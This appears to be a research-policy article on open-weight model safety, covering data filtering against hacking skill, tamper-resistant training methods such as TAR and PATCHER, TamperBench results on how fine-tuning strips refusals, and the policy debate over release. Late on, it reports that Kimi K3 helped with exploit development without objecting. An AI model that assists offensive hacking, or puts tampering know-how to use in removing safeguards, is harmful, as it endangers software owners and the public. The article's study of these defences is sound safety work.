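Post-training raised K3's score by 57 points without the cuts and by 48 with them, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the gain. The effect looks smaller than it is because the score allows three attempts at each task. If every task were equally hard, K3.1 Pro would succeed on 54 per cent of single attempts when trained without the cuts and 43 per cent when trained with them.

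The effect could also be smaller than it looks. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the model passed two fewer tasks after the cuts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Why the two results differ

Moonshot began filtering K3's training data only after pretraining, when the model could already solve a third of the tasks. Removing data from later stages couldn't take away that ability. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered data from the start of pretraining.

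Hacking also relies less on rare facts than virology does. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails, run experiments and correct its mistakes. Ordinary programming teaches these skills, and a coding model would be useless without them. By contrast, a model is unlikely to guess a specialised finding about a virus if it has never read about it.

WMDP-Bio mostly measures memory, whereas Moonshot's test gives the agent the program's source code and a hint, so it is closer to the condition in which O'Brien's filtered models did well because the prompt contained the information they needed.

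K3.1 Pro might also learn more from whatever a filter misses, because it has about 400 times as many parameters as the biology models. No experiment has separated the effect of size from that of the other differences, and Maier notes that Moonshot gave no details of its training data.

Filtering therefore looks most promising for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as parts of biology. It may slightly slow a model's progress in hacking. Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released, so it doesn't show whether further training could recover the lost points.

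### Simulating tampering during training

Unlike ordinary safety training, tamper-resistant training aims to find weights that still make a model behave well after someone has fine-tuned it. The developer copies the model, trains the copy on harmful examples, and checks how much of its safety behaviour is left. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack does less damage, and repeats this process many times.

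TAR, a method that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. It runs a new simulated attack of several steps before every update to the real model. If the attack lasts $T$ steps, each update takes about as much computation as $T + 1$ ordinary training steps, so training with a 100-step attack takes about 100 times as much computation as ordinary training. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because it needed so much computation and was hard to run reliably.

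In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one long simulated attack and records how far the weights moved,

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{attacked}} - \theta .$$

It then reuses that movement for the next $k$ updates. Each update reduces

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

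where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers. The first term keeps the model safe after the simulated attack, the second keeps it safe as released, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The cost per update falls to about $T/k + 1$ steps. With a 100-step attack reused for 100 updates, that is 2 steps instead of 101.

The team also worked out why longer simulations should help. Write $\sigma$ for the relative error in the defender's gradient, compared with the ideal gradient for resisting a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. If the simulation runs for $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the learning rate $\eta$ is small, then approximately

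$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big[M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big],$$

where $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are constants that describe the shape of the two loss functions. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. Reusing $\delta$ adds only a term in $\eta^2$, which is why it does little harm. The first term grows with the length of the real attack however long the simulation is, so a patient attacker still has an advantage. The proof also assumes that the simulated attack uses the same data and learning rate as the real one, which no developer can know in advance.

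### How well PATCHER works

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B and three sets of harmful training data. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer after tampering, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Tampering data | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 51% | 88% | 21% |
| Set B | 56% | 85% | 35% |
| Set C | 57% | 89% | 48% |

PATCHER did best in every row, but by very different amounts. The reductions of 53 to 68 per cent reported in the abstract all come from set A. On set C, the average fell by only 16 per cent. On one benchmark, the model still gave unsafe answers to 71 per cent of prompts, compared with 76 per cent after ordinary safety training. Resistance therefore depends heavily on which data the attacker uses.

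TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training here, although it helped slightly in TamperBench. That may be because the team applied it to such a small model.

The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters. PATCHER would need far more memory on a much bigger model, because simulating full fine-tuning takes as much memory as full fine-tuning itself, and $\delta$ is as large as the model. For Kimi K2, storing $\delta$ alone would take another 2.1 TB at 16 bits.

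### What TamperBench found about defences

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that did the most damage to each model. They tested five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, but PATCHER was not among the defences. Without a defence, the model's worst StrongREJECT score was 0.88.

TAR lowered the worst score to 0.76, but it also made the model much weaker for attackers and ordinary users alike. Even before any tampering, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from about 45 to 18 per cent. Eight points of that fall came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

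CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, preserved the model's general ability. The average score after malicious tampering was 0.85 with or without it. CRL did reduce the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so a defence that doesn't stop attackers can still reduce accidental harm to a model's safety.

The team then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, the average harm score after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, slightly below random guessing, yet the harm score after tampering was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

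Some defences worked better against a weaker form of tampering, with fewer training steps and only a small share of harmful data. After the team tuned Booster's settings for this case, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for the Llama 3 8B base model. A version of TAR lowered the score for Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under full-strength LoRA tampering, harm scores with the same defences were all 0.82 or higher.

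The weakened test poorly represents a determined attacker, who can use as much harmful data as they like. It better represents a careless company whose training data includes a few harmful examples, so Booster might be useful to ordinary fine-tuners.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier work, which found that inventors of defences often reported resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers broke the same defences within several hundred. The results for data filtering and PATCHER may be too optimistic for the same reason, because their inventors ran the tests. TamperBench measured only whether models refuse, so its results provide little evidence on whether a model that lacks the knowledge would fare better.

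### Delaying or withholding the weights

A developer can offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During a gap like this, the developer can watch for misuse and fix problems while it still controls every copy. But twelve days is a short time for a search like TamperBench's, which takes hundreds of training runs.

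The developer can also withhold its strongest models. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond what existing models can do, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a good reason for such a rule. AISI treats it as advance notice of which abilities will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. It found K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, so software companies had about five months between the two to find and fix flaws, though the notice is useful only if they act on it. The rule also needs an outside check, because Moonshot relied on its own benchmark when it decided to release. AISI's result supports Moonshot's claim, since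 Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model.

### Licences, hosting sites and training services

Licences mostly protect the developer's business. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Large companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain sizes must carry its branding. Neither condition applies to internal use.

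Sites that share models can do more, because most people get weights from a few of them. But a takedown doesn't remove existing copies or similar models, which stayed in circulation after Hugging Face removed the modified GLM-5.3.

Companies that train models for customers have much more control than developers of open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues point out that many defences work only if someone oversees the fine-tuning, which those developers can't do. A training service can screen the customer's data, mix in safety examples, test the finished adapter and refuse to hand it over. Researchers have shown that harmful training can get past data screening, so the service should also test each adapter for lost refusals, with extra tests for agents.

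These checks won't stop a skilled customer who has the money to rent a machine and train the model there instead. SphereLab trained an adapter for Kimi K2.6 on a single machine with eight GPUs. The checks are more likely to stop people who can upload a dataset but couldn't set up a training run on a trillion-parameter model themselves.

### The law

The United States relies mainly on voluntary testing. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that told federal agencies to develop a voluntary evaluation process for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The section setting up this process says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Forkast identifies the order as Executive Order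 14409 and gives 1 August as the deadline for developing the process.

The European Union's binding AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts freely licensed open models from some documentation requirements but requires their developers to publish a summary of the training data. A model that took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. Pretraining Kimi K2 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, below that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. By the same estimate, Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold with about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly as many as K2 had.

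These rules rarely apply to people who modify models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treated someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the change took more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on ten million tokens takes about two millionths of that threshold. Computation is a poor measure of risk here, since removing refusals takes very little of it. Other laws, such as those against hacking, still apply to what people do with the modified model.

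China may restrict some releases through export controls. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment later that month. If the final rules count offering a model for download worldwide as an export, they could affect the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models.

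### The case for open release

The best-known recent defence of open weights is an industry letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories that day, and Microsoft later reported more than 270. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026), but OpenAI and Google signed later.

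The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and lower prices for AI, cloud computing and chips. They say customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work and avoid depending on one supplier. In their view, many researchers can also examine the same model and find its flaws, and defenders can use the model to study attacks. They also warn that closed models can be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them could create single points of failure.

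Some signatories would profit from wider use of open-weight models. Shepard (2026) notes that it could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent limits that the US government might impose in the name of safety. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* instead accuses a few leading labs of describing open models as dangerous and presenting their own closed models as the defence. Commercial interest is a reason to check both sides' evidence, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

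The research argument for open weights has strong support. Hossain and colleagues had to change the weights of 21 models to compare them, and O'Brien's team published its models so others could study the effects of filtering. But much of this work needs only small models.

The privacy argument for releasing weights is also weaker for very large models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, so few organisations can run the model themselves, and most users have to send their data to a hosting company. Those companies compete, which still gives customers more choice than a closed model would. But a hospital that wants to keep its records on site would probably get more use from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The case for releasing the largest models depends more on competition, defence and research into large models than on privacy.

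### The case for restraint

The main argument for restraint is that developers can postpone a release but can't undo one. The letter itself accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and can't easily trace modified versions. O'Brien and colleagues call unrestricted modification the defining challenge for open-weight safety. When the risks are unclear, waiting is therefore worthwhile even if it has some disadvantages, especially if tests could soon settle the question.

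The weak safeguards of recent models add to the case. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive hacking in the UK and US tests without objecting.

Policymakers and developers can support restraint without supporting a ban. Moonshot publishes weights but says it won't extend the frontier of hacking ability. China's draft would restrict certain technologies. AISI acknowledges that open weights help with private hosting and safety research, but warns that safeguards can be removed. The main disagreement is over how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private.

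By contrast, the letter argues that if attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need comparable tools. Moonshot says open models could help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. But finding a flaw helps both sides, and a defender has to repair it before an attacker can use it. By cutting data, Moonshot may also have made the model slightly worse for defenders, because attack and defence require largely the same skills.

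Closed models can serve some of these defenders. A developer could give stronger tools to security teams whose identity it has checked, much as O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to sensitive biology databases. That wouldn't help a bank that can't send its code to an outside company, or a volunteer who maintains an old program and doesn't qualify for access.

### The argument from marginal risk

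Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. If a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, one more model with it changes little. On Moonshot's test, the released K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which supports the argument that releasing it added little risk. The version without the cuts would have scored above DeepSeek's model.

In July, CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, which was higher than any earlier open-weight model's score. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. K3 therefore added new ability compared with other open-weight models, but not compared with closed ones. Open-weight models are the better comparison for misuse, because a closed model's owner can block an attacker.

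Comparing each model only with the last open release also lets small steps add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their assessment of gpt-oss. K3.1 Pro looks acceptable next to DeepSeek's score, and the next model could then look acceptable next to K3.1 Pro's. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 33 per cent on Moonshot's test, and K3.1 Pro, released in November, scored 81 per cent.

Supporters of open release have a fair reply, that holding one model back achieves little if another developer publishes something similar soon. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows how soon that can be. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark. Closed models began to score in 2026, and Irregular describes open-weight ones as advancing quickly along the same path. The extra harm from a release is then roughly

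$$\text{extra harm} = (\text{added harm per month}) \times (\text{months until a similar release}).$$

If a rival will publish an equally capable model in two months, delaying a release prevents at most two months of added harm. A joint delay by several developers could prevent much more.

If DeepSeek's model already gives attackers most of what K3.1 Pro offers, it also gives defenders, researchers and businesses much of the same. A developer that claims its model adds almost nothing for attackers but a great deal for defenders needs to show where the two groups' needs differ. For example, the model might be much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, or it might run on cheaper hardware in places where defenders have few other options. Moonshot measured only how well K3.1 Pro exploits flaws. Testing how well it repairs them, with and without the data cuts, would show whether the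 cuts helped defenders or merely weakened the model for everyone.
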